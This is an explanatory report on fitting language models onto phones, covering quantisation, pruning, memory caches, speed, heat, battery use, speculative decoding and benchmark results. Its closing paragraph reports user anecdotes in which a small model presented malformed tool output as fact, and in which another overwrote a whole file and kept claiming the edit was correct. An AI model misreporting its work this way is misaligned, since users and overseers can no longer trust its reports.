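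The student is often a smaller model, but it can also be a low-precision copy of the teacher. In *Ternix*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made such a copy of Qwen3.5 9B by rounding every weight to one of three values. They then trained the copy to match the original's predictions on about 650 million tokens of general knowledge, code, mathematics and dialogue in English and Chinese. They also added a second kind of scale, which adjusts each input to a group and has little overhead because all the outputs of a layer share it.

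| Model | File size | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B at 16 bits (the teacher) | 19.31 GB | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B at 4 bits | 6.17 GB | 64.7 |
| Ternix 9B, three-valued | 2.53 GB | 50.2 |
| MiniCPM5 2B at 4 bits | 1.56 GB | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 2.02 GB | 47.6 |

Ternix, the three-valued model, kept 77% of its teacher's average score. The more relevant comparison for a phone is with MiniCPM5, an ordinary small model whose file is almost a gigabyte smaller, and Ternix barely beat it. Ternix was better at school mathematics, by 69.7 to 58.9, but worse at both coding tests. A developer with 2.5 GB available can't assume that a heavily compressed large model is the best use of it.

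PrismML reports much smaller losses, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, while PrismML let its models reason at length. Larger models also tend to tolerate compression better. The training method makes a big difference too. With the same data and 5,000 training steps, a model trained with Ternix scored 61% on the school mathematics test, while one trained with an earlier method, BitDistill, scored 22%. PrismML's card compares Bonsai only with other models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much better Bonsai is than a model designed for a phone.

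### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the model's output, instead of storing weights in fewer bits. Developers often train the remaining weights for a while to recover lost performance.

Deleting scattered weights saves less memory than one might expect, because the file has to record which weights are missing. If a developer deletes half the weights of a 4-bit model and uses one bit per position to mark whether the weight was kept, average storage per original weight falls only from 4 bits to 3. Deleting a whole channel, one of the internal signals that a layer computes, avoids this overhead. It removes every weight that produces or uses the channel, including some useful ones, and leaves a smaller calculation.

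When pruning a model, developers can also choose layer by layer whether to keep individual channels or whole groups of them. *Probabilistic State Space Enumeration in Neural Network Computation* (2026) prunes six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, it compares the two options on 4,096 tokens of held-out text, leaving the other layers intact.

Three-valued quantisation also does some pruning, since setting a weight to zero removes its connection. In the worked example above, it removed half the connections.

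### Tables that can stay in storage

The lookup tables that Gemma 4's phone models can leave in storage hold embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, and each table has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Most models look up a token's embedding once, before the first layer. Gemma 4 E2B also has per-layer embeddings, a separate set for each layer that gives it extra information about the token. The tables account for about 2.8 billion of the model's 5.1 billion parameters.

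The model card that i2so copied lists the main text weights at as little as 0.8 GB in memory and the embeddings at 1.12 GB in a file on the phone's storage. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, the embeddings take up only about 4.3 KB per token, which even slow storage can supply quickly.

Google also quantises both parts, using a mix of 2, 4 and 8 bits. Dividing 0.8 GB by the 2.3 billion effective parameters gives about 2.8 bits per parameter. The models for images and sound load only when an app needs them.

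In tests that allowed for 2,048 tokens of text, E2B used 1,733 MB of memory when run on the main processor of a Samsung S26 Ultra and 607 MB on that of an iPhone 17 Pro. Much of this difference probably comes from how memory was measured. The Android figure includes the parts of the stored model file that are in memory, while the Apple figure leaves out those that the system could discard. On the iPhone's graphics processor, the model used 1,450 MB.

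The tables do make Gemma harder to compress. In *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, ndurner (2026) found that several popular conversions for Apple devices produced garbage. ndurner quotes another developer's explanation that these layers multiply their output by a learned number, which magnifies the rounding error. That developer fixed the problem by leaving the embeddings at 16 bits. At that precision, 2.8 billion parameters take 5.6 GB of storage, five times as much as in Google's own version. Other conversions handled text normally but had broken or missing weights for images and sound.

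### Smaller caches

Design also determines how fast the KV cache grows. Letting attention heads share keys and values cuts the cache to a sixth of its size in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, as the earlier calculation showed. In Qwen3.6 27B, the base of the first Bonsai, only 16 of the 64 layers keep keys and values for every token. The other 48 use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size summary with each new token. Their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the summary can't preserve every detail.

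If all 64 layers kept a full cache at 16 bits, a text of 262,000 tokens would need about 69 GB. Restricting the cache to 16 layers reduces this to 17 GB, and storing it at 4 bits reduces it further to 4.3 GB, the figure on the card that squ0sh copied. PrismML describes the 4-bit cache as nearly lossless.

That is still too much for the phone version of Bonsai, which would need 9.4 GB in total to use its full window. An iPhone has even less room for the cache, because Apple's MLX format stores a second number, which Bonsai doesn't need, for each group of weights. In this format, the model used 5.9 GB with 4,000 tokens and an uncompressed cache, almost all the memory an iPhone app can use. With a 4-bit cache, the model and roughly 20,000 tokens would fit in 6 GB, which is enough for a long report but less than a tenth of the advertised window.

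### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their results. Developers often include the number of active parameters in a model's name, after an "A". Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

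With this design, the model needs much less computation than an ordinary one with 35 billion parameters, but its file is no smaller. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must be available. At 4 bits, the weights would take 17.5 GB, far more than a phone can hold in memory, even though each token uses only about 1.5 GB of them. At one-bit Bonsai's 1.125 bits per weight, they would still take 4.9 GB.

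Leaving the experts in storage, as Gemma does with its embeddings, is much harder. The phone can look up a token's row in the embedding table as soon as it has the token, before it calculates anything. The router can't select a layer's experts until the earlier layers have finished, and the phone then has to fetch large blocks of weights instead of a few kilobytes.

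## Speed, battery drain and heat

A model that fits in a phone's memory can still be too slow to use, or it can heat the phone until the operating system slows the chip. The chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt. The model then writes its answer in a phase called decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth, the gigabytes per second that the chip can read from main memory.

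### Why writing is slower than reading

In both prefill and decode, the chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs about 3 billion operations per token. During prefill, the chip can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds of prompt tokens. During decode, the chip has only one new token to process, so it uses each weight once and has to fetch it again for the next token.

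Measurements in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) show that the graphics processor (GPU) of a Xiaomi 15 can perform about 4.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 60 GB a second. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 0.9 GB, reading its weights takes 15 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.7 milliseconds, so the GPU spends most of decode waiting for memory. For a 500-token prompt, the arithmetic takes about 350 milliseconds, far longer than reading the weights.

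Decode speed therefore has a ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

With memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second, a phone can generate at most 67 tokens a second with a 0.9 GB model and 15 with the 3.9 GB one-bit Bonsai 27B. This limit matters most for models that reason at length before they answer. A 4,000-token chain of reasoning takes at least a minute on the smaller model and more than four minutes on Bonsai. At the 11 tokens a second that PrismML reports for Bonsai on an iPhone 17 Pro, the same chain takes about six minutes.

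Good software already gets close to the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows. On the Xiaomi 15, Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated 54 tokens a second on the main processor (CPU). Qwen 2.5 7B, which takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits, generated 13, compared with a maximum of about 15. To go much faster, a phone needs more memory bandwidth or a way to read fewer bytes per token.

Compression reduces the number of bytes a phone must read from memory to generate each token. PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* compares one-bit and 4-bit models with 8 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The one-bit model generated 44 tokens a second and the 4-bit model 14, but they processed prompts at almost the same speed, 377 and 348 tokens a second. This is as expected if memory bandwidth limits text generation (decode) and arithmetic limits prompt processing (prefill).

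For each new token, the model reads the KV cache as well as the weights. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the cache of a full 32,768-token conversation is about as large as the weights, so the ceiling on speed halves to about 33 tokens a second.

### CPU, GPU and NPU

A phone chip has three processors that can run a language model, and they share main memory. The CPU is the most flexible but has the least arithmetic power. The GPU performs many similar calculations at once, and the NPU performs even more. On the Xiaomi 15, the NPU reached about 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 2.5 trillion for the GPU and less than 0.4 trillion for the CPU.

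Cai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Beijing Jiaotong University, tested five open-weight models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters on four phones. They used five software frameworks and tried each processor that the framework supported, for more than 400 configurations in all. These are some of their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a OnePlus 15:

| Processor | Software | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second | Energy per written token |
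|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 0.10 J |
| GPU | llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 0.14 J |
| NPU | GENIE | 1,464 | 23 | 0.32 J |
| NPU | MLLM | 967 | 34 | 0.09 J |
| NPU | MNN | 701 | 10 | 0.25 J |
| NPU | llama.cpp | 115 | 33 | 0.16 J |

With the right software, the NPU was by far the fastest at prefill. In decode it was slower than both other processors, and with GENIE, Qualcomm's own framework, it used about three times as much energy per token as the CPU. How efficiently an NPU writes text depends heavily on the software, although phone makers often advertise NPUs as the efficient way to run AI.

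One reason is that the NPU read from main memory at 39.7 GB a second, compared with 57 to 60 for the CPU and GPU, which lowers the maximum speed of a 0.9 GB model from 67 tokens a second to 44. A second route, through a small fast memory inside the NPU, could in theory carry 74 GB a second. To use it fully, programmers have to schedule the copying by hand so that it overlaps with the calculation.

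The NPU also depends on the CPU to send it operations. Generating one token takes about 533 of them. Many need only 1 to 3 microseconds of calculation, while a round trip between the two processors takes 20 to 30 microseconds. If every operation needed its own round trip, the trips would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token, about as long as the CPU needs to read all the weights of a 0.9 GB model.

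NPU software usually fixes the size of every calculation in advance, so it has to reserve room for a long conversation even when the current one is short. The extra room slows the generation of every token. Preparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B for 4,096 tokens instead of 16 cut its decode speed by a fifth.

Cai and colleagues conclude that CPUs are generally the fastest at decode, but their table shows that the NPU generated text faster than the CPU or GPU on all three phones where GENIE ran Qwen 2.5 7B. On the OnePlus 15, for example, the NPU produced 16.8 tokens a second and the CPU 14.3. The version of the model run on the NPU rounded the intermediate results as well as the weights, which made it worse at predicting text.

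By Google's figures, Gemma 4 E2B runs faster on the GPU than on the CPU. On a Samsung S26 Ultra it wrote 52 tokens a second on the GPU and 47 on the CPU, and on an iPhone 17 Pro it wrote 56 and 25. The GPU's advantage was much larger in prefill. The Samsung's GPU processed 3,808 tokens a second and its CPU 557, and the first word appeared after 0.3 seconds on the GPU instead of 1.8. The best processor for decode varies with the phone, the model and the software, so an app developer has to test each combination.

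Most people's phones will be slower than those in the Tsinghua tests. All four were Qualcomm phones with 16 GB of memory, which only 6.2% of the phones in AnTuTu's sample had. The researchers also cooled each phone to below 28 °C before a test, turned the screen off and stopped background apps. None of the phones got hot enough to slow down.

### The same chip with different software

In the table above, GENIE processed the prompt almost 13 times as fast as llama.cpp on the same NPU. The NPU has one unit for multiplying matrices and another for working on lists of numbers, and the matrix unit is about 24 times as powerful at 16-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues read llama.cpp's source code and found that its matrix multiplication used only the weaker unit. MNN, a framework from Alibaba, used Qualcomm's fast routines but left part of each layer on the CPU. Moving data between the CPU and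 NPU slowed it to about half of GENIE's speed.

Software bugs can also corrupt a model's output. Two of the five models produced useless predictions when llama.cpp ran them on the NPU, though the same files worked normally on the CPU and GPU. The researchers traced the fault to code that read from the wrong part of memory.

An open-weight model can still depend on a chip maker for speed. Anyone can inspect and repair llama.cpp's NPU code, but the three faster frameworks all rely on closed routines from Qualcomm.

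Two studies measured very different speeds on phones with the same Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a Galaxy S24 Ultra with the MLC-LLM framework and got about 11 tokens a second. Cai and colleagues used a Xiaomi 14 and got 17 tokens a second with MLC-LLM on the GPU and 46 with MNN on the CPU. The Galaxy also took 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt, which the iPhone 16 Pro processed in half a second. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute most of that delay to the framework and to their choice to feed it the prompt in small pieces, which kept the phone cooler.

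*HybridInfer* (2026), a study of when to run a model on a phone and when to send the request elsewhere, found that its test app crashed after roughly 4 to 12 questions in a row when using MLC-LLM. The crash logs pointed to MLC-LLM and the GPU's driver. Heat made the crashes more likely, but they also happened when the phone was cool.

Apple's software also has gaps. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained small add-ons to a model on an iPhone 17 Pro. They found that MLX, Apple's framework, had fast code for the slowest step of training, but that the code was incorrect and MLX never used it. Their fix, now part of MLX, made training 1.47 times as fast and cut its energy use by a third. Only one of ten other frameworks they examined had fast code for that step.

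### How a phone keeps itself cool

A phone has no fan, so heat from the chip has to leave through the case, which the user is holding. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 42 °C as the comfortable limit for the back of a phone. In its tests, the back passed 42 °C within 100 seconds and 45 °C within 200 when a model ran with the NPU and memory at their highest frequencies.

The operating system responds by throttling, which usually means lowering the frequency at which the chip works. A chip's power use depends on frequency and voltage:

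*power ∝ frequency × voltage²*

When a phone throttles its processor, the lower frequency also lets the chip run at a lower voltage. If both fall by 20%, power falls by almost half, because it scales roughly with frequency times voltage squared (0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51). Throttling therefore reduces heat efficiently, but it slows prefill, and it also slows decode if the system lowers the memory's frequency. Some systems pause the model altogether.

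Tummalapalli and colleagues tested how sustained use affects speed by having two phones write the same essay 20 times, with a one-second gap between runs, in a room at about 22 °C. The iPhone 16 Pro started at up to 40.5 tokens a second. The paper's abstract gives a drop of about 40% within three runs, while the discussion gives 27%. The phone averaged 25 tokens a second from the third run to the sixteenth, 38% below its peak, and 23.7 over the last four. These averages are consistent with a drop spread over the third and fourth runs. Each essay took 20 to 35 seconds, so most of the slowdown had happened after about two minutes of writing.

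The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, starting at about 12 tokens a second and settling near 10, but this doesn't show that it handles heat better than the iPhone. It generated text at less than half the iPhone's speed, its screen was off, and the researchers had chosen settings that kept it cool. In earlier runs without those settings, the system forced the GPU down to its lowest frequency. The researchers also tested only one phone of each kind.

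Speed after the first few minutes matters a great deal for agents that work without a break, but little for someone who asks an occasional question, because the phone cools between questions. Short pauses may not help these agents much. In *HybridInfer*, the phone's surface cooled within one or two minutes of rest, but the processor stayed hot for far longer. Geyko and colleagues found that training slowed to about half its initial speed within minutes, and none of the schedules of pauses and bursts they tried recovered the lost speed.

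App developers have few ways to manage heat on an iPhone. According to Geyko and colleagues, an app can't choose the chip's frequency and can read only a four-level heat indicator, not a temperature. It can pause between stretches of work or request a steady, lower speed from the system. On their iPhone 17 Pro, an app lost access to the GPU within seconds of leaving the screen. An open-weight agent that uses the GPU would therefore have to stay on screen with the display on, which uses more power.

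### Energy per token and an hour of use

Energy use grows quickly with model size. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, had eight open-weight models summarise a document in at most 100 tokens on the CPU of a Galaxy S25 Ultra, with 30 runs for each configuration. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, used about 50 joules per summary, and Gemma 2 9B used more than 300. These figures include the energy used to process the prompt but exclude what the phone uses when idle.

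Estimating battery life from energy per token requires knowing how many tokens people use. Zou and colleagues cite a finding that people read 4.8 tokens a second on average, or about 17,000 in an hour of non-stop reading. Geyko and colleagues give the iPhone 17 Pro's battery capacity as 55,600 joules. The last column below combines these figures, except for Bonsai 27B, where it uses that model's own battery test.

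| Model and phone | Joules per token | Battery used by an hour of text at reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, OnePlus 15 CPU (main chip only) | 0.10 | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Galaxy S24 Ultra (screen off) | 0.15 | 5% |
| Bonsai 8B, one-bit, iPhone 17 Pro Max | 0.24 | 8% |
| 8B model at 4 bits, iPhone 17 Pro Max | 0.51 | 16% |
| Qwen2 0.5B, Galaxy S25 Ultra CPU | 0.5 | 16% |
| Bonsai 27B, one-bit, iPhone 17 Pro Max | at least 0.8 | 26% |
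| Gemma 2 9B, Galaxy S25 Ultra CPU | 3 or more | over 90% |

The screen would use additional energy. The rows are only roughly comparable because Cai and colleagues read energy counters inside the main chip, while Ehsani and colleagues measured the energy drawn from the battery. Ehsani's figures also spread the energy used to process the prompt over a short answer. That may partly explain why the 0.5-billion-parameter model seems to use far more energy per token than the larger Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The safest comparisons are between models in the same study.

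The Decoder reports a battery test in which a phone running Bonsai 27B wrote about 672 tokens for each percentage point of charge. At that rate, a 4,000-token chain of reasoning would use 6% of the battery. At 11 tokens a second, the phone loses about one percentage point a minute, so an agent that wrote continuously for an hour would use nearly 60%. The phone began to throttle slightly after a little over five minutes.

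Tummalapalli and colleagues recorded a 5% drop in the iPhone's charge while a small model wrote 20 essays continuously over about 11 minutes, a rate of around 27% an hour. But Geyko and colleagues found that their iPhone reported its charge to apps almost entirely in steps of 5%. If the older iPhone in the Tummalapalli test does the same, the drop was a single step and the true figure could be quite different. The Samsung lost 7% in about 50 minutes, most of which it spent processing prompts slowly.

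Running a model on the phone also uses more of the phone's energy than sending the request to a data centre. When Zou and colleagues tested a model on polishing a piece of text, the phone drew at least 38% more power when it ran the model itself. Their comparison doesn't include the power the data centre used.

Ehsani and colleagues judged models of up to about 3 billion parameters practical for interactive use on the S25 Ultra. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models took well over 10 seconds to generate up to 100 tokens. In preliminary tests, the models were unreliable on cheaper phones because those phones had too little memory and overheated easily.

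### Slowing down on purpose

Phones can often generate text faster than people can read it, so a phone can save energy by generating text more slowly. Zou and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, built EnerInfer to do this. It predicts how fast a model will run and how much power it will use at each combination of NPU and memory frequencies. It then picks the most efficient combination that reaches a set speed, such as 10 tokens a second.

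On a high-end phone, this slowed Qwen2 1.5B from 16.8 to 10.1 tokens a second and produced 50% more tokens per joule. The gain was 65% with a different model and about 26% on a mid-range phone. These figures count only the energy used by the NPU and memory. Across phones and a laptop, the whole device used only 4 to 11% less energy, because the screen and other parts also drew power and writing took only about half the time.

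The effect on heat was larger. Starting at 37 °C, the researchers ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B without a break until the back of the phone reached 42 °C:

| Setting | Time to reach 42 °C | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Highest frequencies | 40 seconds | 690 |
| Most efficient frequencies | 165 seconds | 1,784 |
| The same, adjusted to the predicted temperature | about 218 seconds | about 2,280 |

Slower text generation doesn't suit every task. Users don't read along while a model works through a 4,000-token chain of reasoning, so they wait longer for the answer.

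It also needs to control frequencies, which ordinary apps can't do. Cai and colleagues found savings of a similar size, including a roughly 50% cut in CPU energy use for a 13% loss of speed, but they used phones they had unlocked to gain full control. For now, phone makers can apply these savings to their built-in models much more easily than independent developers can apply them to open-weight models.

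### Speculative decoding

Developers can exceed the decode ceiling by having the phone generate several tokens each time it reads the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps those before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token, and the drafter continues from there. A correct implementation doesn't change the quality of the text, because the main model accepts or supplies every token.

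It works because the processor has spare arithmetic capacity during decode. In the earlier example, checking five positions would take about 3.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, well under the 15 milliseconds needed to read the weights.

The gain depends on how often the drafter guesses right. If it drafts *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *a*, then on average:

*tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)*

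Suppose the drafter proposes four tokens, each of which takes a tenth as long as a pass of the main model:

| Chance that a guess is right | Tokens per pass | Speed compared with normal decode |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.9 times |

Bad guesses can make the phone slower than it was without a drafter. Google released drafters for Gemma 4 and reports speed gains of up to 2.2 times on phone GPUs and 1.5 times on CPUs. For E2B on a CPU, it recommends using the drafter for summarising, rewriting and coding, but warns that free-form writing may become slightly slower. Much of the text in a summary or rewrite follows from the prompt, so it is easier to guess. Google's *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* adds that a careless implementation can create new delays between the drafter and the main model. Bonsai 27B also comes with a drafter,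 but PrismML reports its 1.34-fold gain on Nvidia hardware, not on a phone.

A separate drafter often takes up more than 1 GB of memory, according to Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*. Their system instead takes its guesses from documents in the prompt, which suits tasks such as answering questions about a user's files. In an ordinary version of this method, about 22% of the NPU's capacity went to guesses that the model rejected, and most of the rest sat idle because the drafts were too short.

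Chen and colleagues made the drafts longer by reusing rejected guesses, since about 38% of these became correct a few words later. They also used the model's own predictions from prefill to choose better guesses, and loaded the NPU's decode program while the phone was still processing the prompt. On three phones, the full system ran 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast as ordinary decoding, depending on the model and task, and cut energy use by a factor of 1.11 to 4.18. Ehsani and colleagues had warned that speculative decoding might use more energy because it runs two models at once, a problem avoided by a system that needs no second model.

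A mixture-of-experts model also saves energy because it uses only some of its weights for each token. In tests by Ehsani and colleagues, OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, used about as much energy as ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion. Switching between two 4-bit formats made little difference to energy use, and the slightly smaller format used more because the phone had to do extra work to unpack it. Compression saves substantial energy only when it makes the model much smaller, as in PrismML's comparison of one-bit and 4-bit models.

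Speculative decoding can help with models too large for a phone's memory. In *Lever*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a small drafter in memory and left the main model in flash storage. Without speculative decoding, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model run from flash on a OnePlus 12 took just over a second per token, and the phone spent 91% of that time reading from storage. With it, the main model checked several of the drafter's guesses at once, so the phone read the weights less often.

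Checking guesses took longer than on a server, because a phone's processors can't work on as many tokens at once. Lever therefore drafts only the guesses most likely to be worth the time and drops unpromising ones partway through the check. On average, it was 2.93 times as fast as plain decoding from flash and 1.5 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding. For the 8-billion-parameter model, an average gain would mean almost 3 tokens a second, which is still slower than most people read.

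## What phone-sized models can and cannot do

The best phone-sized models can solve some competition mathematics problems, write short programs and operate other software. They store far fewer facts than large models and often fail at tasks that take many steps.

### Scores on mathematics, coding, science and tool use

Google DeepMind ran every size of Gemma 4 through the same tests. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, needs a data-centre chip or a powerful PC.

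| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 44.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 60.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 |
| τ²-Bench (helping simulated customers) | 24.5 | 42.2 | 76.9 |

Guessing would score about 25 on GPQA Diamond, which offers four answers to each question, so E2B's 43.4 is only about 18 points better than chance. E2B fails about three in four customer-service tasks on τ²-Bench. The one-bit Bonsai 27B is far better at mathematics than either phone version but generates text much more slowly.

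OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 85 on GPQA Diamond and 87 on MMLU-Pro, according to the research group Epoch AI. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same, so on those two tests the last column reasonably represents the frontier (the most capable models) of mid-2025. Frontier models have improved since then, so phone-sized models are further behind than the table suggests.

Small models have improved quickly too. E2B uses less than a tenth as many parameters in its main calculation as Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in March 2025, but scores higher in mathematics (37.5 to 20.8), coding (44.0 to 29.1) and τ²-Bench (24.5 to 16.2). Part of the gain probably comes from reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 did not do in this comparison. Gemma 3 27B still scores higher on MMLU-Pro (67.6 to 60.0), which depends more on knowledge.

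Some newer models of similar size score higher. *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (Liquid AI, 2026) compares the company's own open-weight model with Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Liquid model has 2.6 billion parameters, needs less than 2.5 GB of memory and generates about 30 tokens a second on a phone. Qwen3.5 9B needs more than 6 GB at 4 bits, which makes it slightly too big for the phone-sized range.

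| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.9 | 26.3 | 34.3 | 49.3 | 56.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 59.4 | 54.9 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 69.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling outside functions) | 56.9 | 37.0 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | −29.5 | −74.5 | −49.0 | −54.3 | −50.4 |

Liquid AI chose these tests and ran them itself. It reported a score of 54.9 for E2B on LiveCodeBench, while Google reported 44.0 for the same model on the same version of the test. How a company runs a test can evidently change a score by ten points, so a small lead in one company's table is weak evidence that a model is better.

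AA-Omniscience deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. All five models scored below zero, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Liquid model's lead doesn't prove that it knows more, because a model can also raise its score by declining more often.

### Why small models reason better than they remember

A model that has learned a method for multiplying can apply it to numbers that weren't in its training text. But it has to store the year a particular bridge opened, because no method can produce that year. Better training can fit more methods into the same number of parameters, although each unrelated fact still needs its own space.

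Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models' factual knowledge with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among open-weight models, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, which needs much more reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

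On Li's trend line, a typical 2-billion-parameter model scores about 29%, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Li gives no marks for declining to answer, so the scores may understate the knowledge of models that often decline.

Reasoning at length helps much less with recall than with mathematics. In 30 comparisons of a model with and without its reasoning mode, reasoning added 2.3 points on average. The benefit was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the model has stored it.

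### How many facts fit in 2 billion parameters

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The random choices total about 48 bits per person, plus a little for the name.

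The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. For a phone model, that gives:

*2 billion parameters × 2 bits = 4 billion bits, or 500 MB*

The phone model has enough capacity for roughly 80 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the total is close to 14 billion, the phone model could hold about 29% of it.

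Real models probably store less than 2 bits per parameter, because reaching that level required about 1,000 encounters with each fact during training. With 100 encounters, storage fell to 1 bit. When only one token in eight came from useful text, storage fell to about a twentieth of its previous level. Marking the useful text with its source, such as a website's name, limited the loss to half.

Other experiments give different figures because they measure different things. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random sequences. That figure measures raw memorisation, whereas the biography experiments also tested whether a model could use what it had stored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models trained on random labels.

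| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 7.2 billion bits |
| Biographies, 1,000 encounters | 2 | 4 billion bits |
| Biographies, 100 encounters | 1 | 2 billion bits |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 1.6 billion bits |
| Biographies, after 4-bit rounding | 0.7 | 1.4 billion bits |

The last row matters because most phone models use about 4 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits removed no stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of it. They used an older rounding method, and their models held nearly as much knowledge as they could store. Ordinary models seem to lose much less, since Qwen3.6 27B kept nearly all of its average score at about 5 bits per weight.

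*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that a model stores a fixed number of bits per parameter. The team looked for the narrowest network that could learn a list of random facts perfectly, training each one on the list up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width. They argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned the training too little.

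The longest list tested had only 49,920 facts, and the embedding table, counted separately, grew with the list. The result suggests that ordinary training wastes capacity, but exponential growth can't continue at phone scale. Two billion weights at 4 bits each take 1 GB, and no training method can store more than 8 billion bits in a 1 GB file.

### What search can make up for

Google DeepMind warns users that its models "are not knowledge bases". An app can compensate by looking up a fact and adding it to the prompt, so the model only has to read it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, search raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 19.5% to 26.5% and the 26-billion-parameter version's from 8.7% to 17.2%. Google published no such figures for the phone versions.

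Search usually requires an internet connection. Google's AI Edge Gallery app lets Gemma look things up in Wikipedia and on maps, but The Decoder notes that these tools need the internet even though the model runs on the phone. Using them also reveals the search terms to another service.

An app could keep the reference material on the phone instead. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, which is roughly 27 GB of plain text and would fit on a phone with 128 GB of storage. The stored copy wouldn't include recent events, and the retrieved passages would still take up space in the KV cache.

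A model also has to choose good search terms and recognise when a result doesn't answer the question. Liquid AI tested this with BrowseComp+, a set of hard questions that require repeated searching. E2B answered 8% correctly, E4B 16%, and both the Liquid model and Qwen3.5 9B about 27%. Search therefore helps most with simple lookups, where one good result contains the answer.

### From test scores to reliable use

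A model can write a correct function call and still fail at the larger task. The Liquid model scored 56.9 on function calling but only 5.7 on the banking part of the customer-service test τ³-Bench. None of the other four models did better, and E2B scored 3.4.

Two users described such failures in comments on Liquid AI's article. In one case, a tool returned data in the wrong format and the model presented it as fact. Gemma 4 E4B handled a similar task without that error. In the second case, the model overwrote a whole file while trying to edit it, and kept reporting that the edit was correct even after rereading the file. These are anecdotes, but they show that an agent's mistakes can be hard to catch because its report of its own work may also be wrong.

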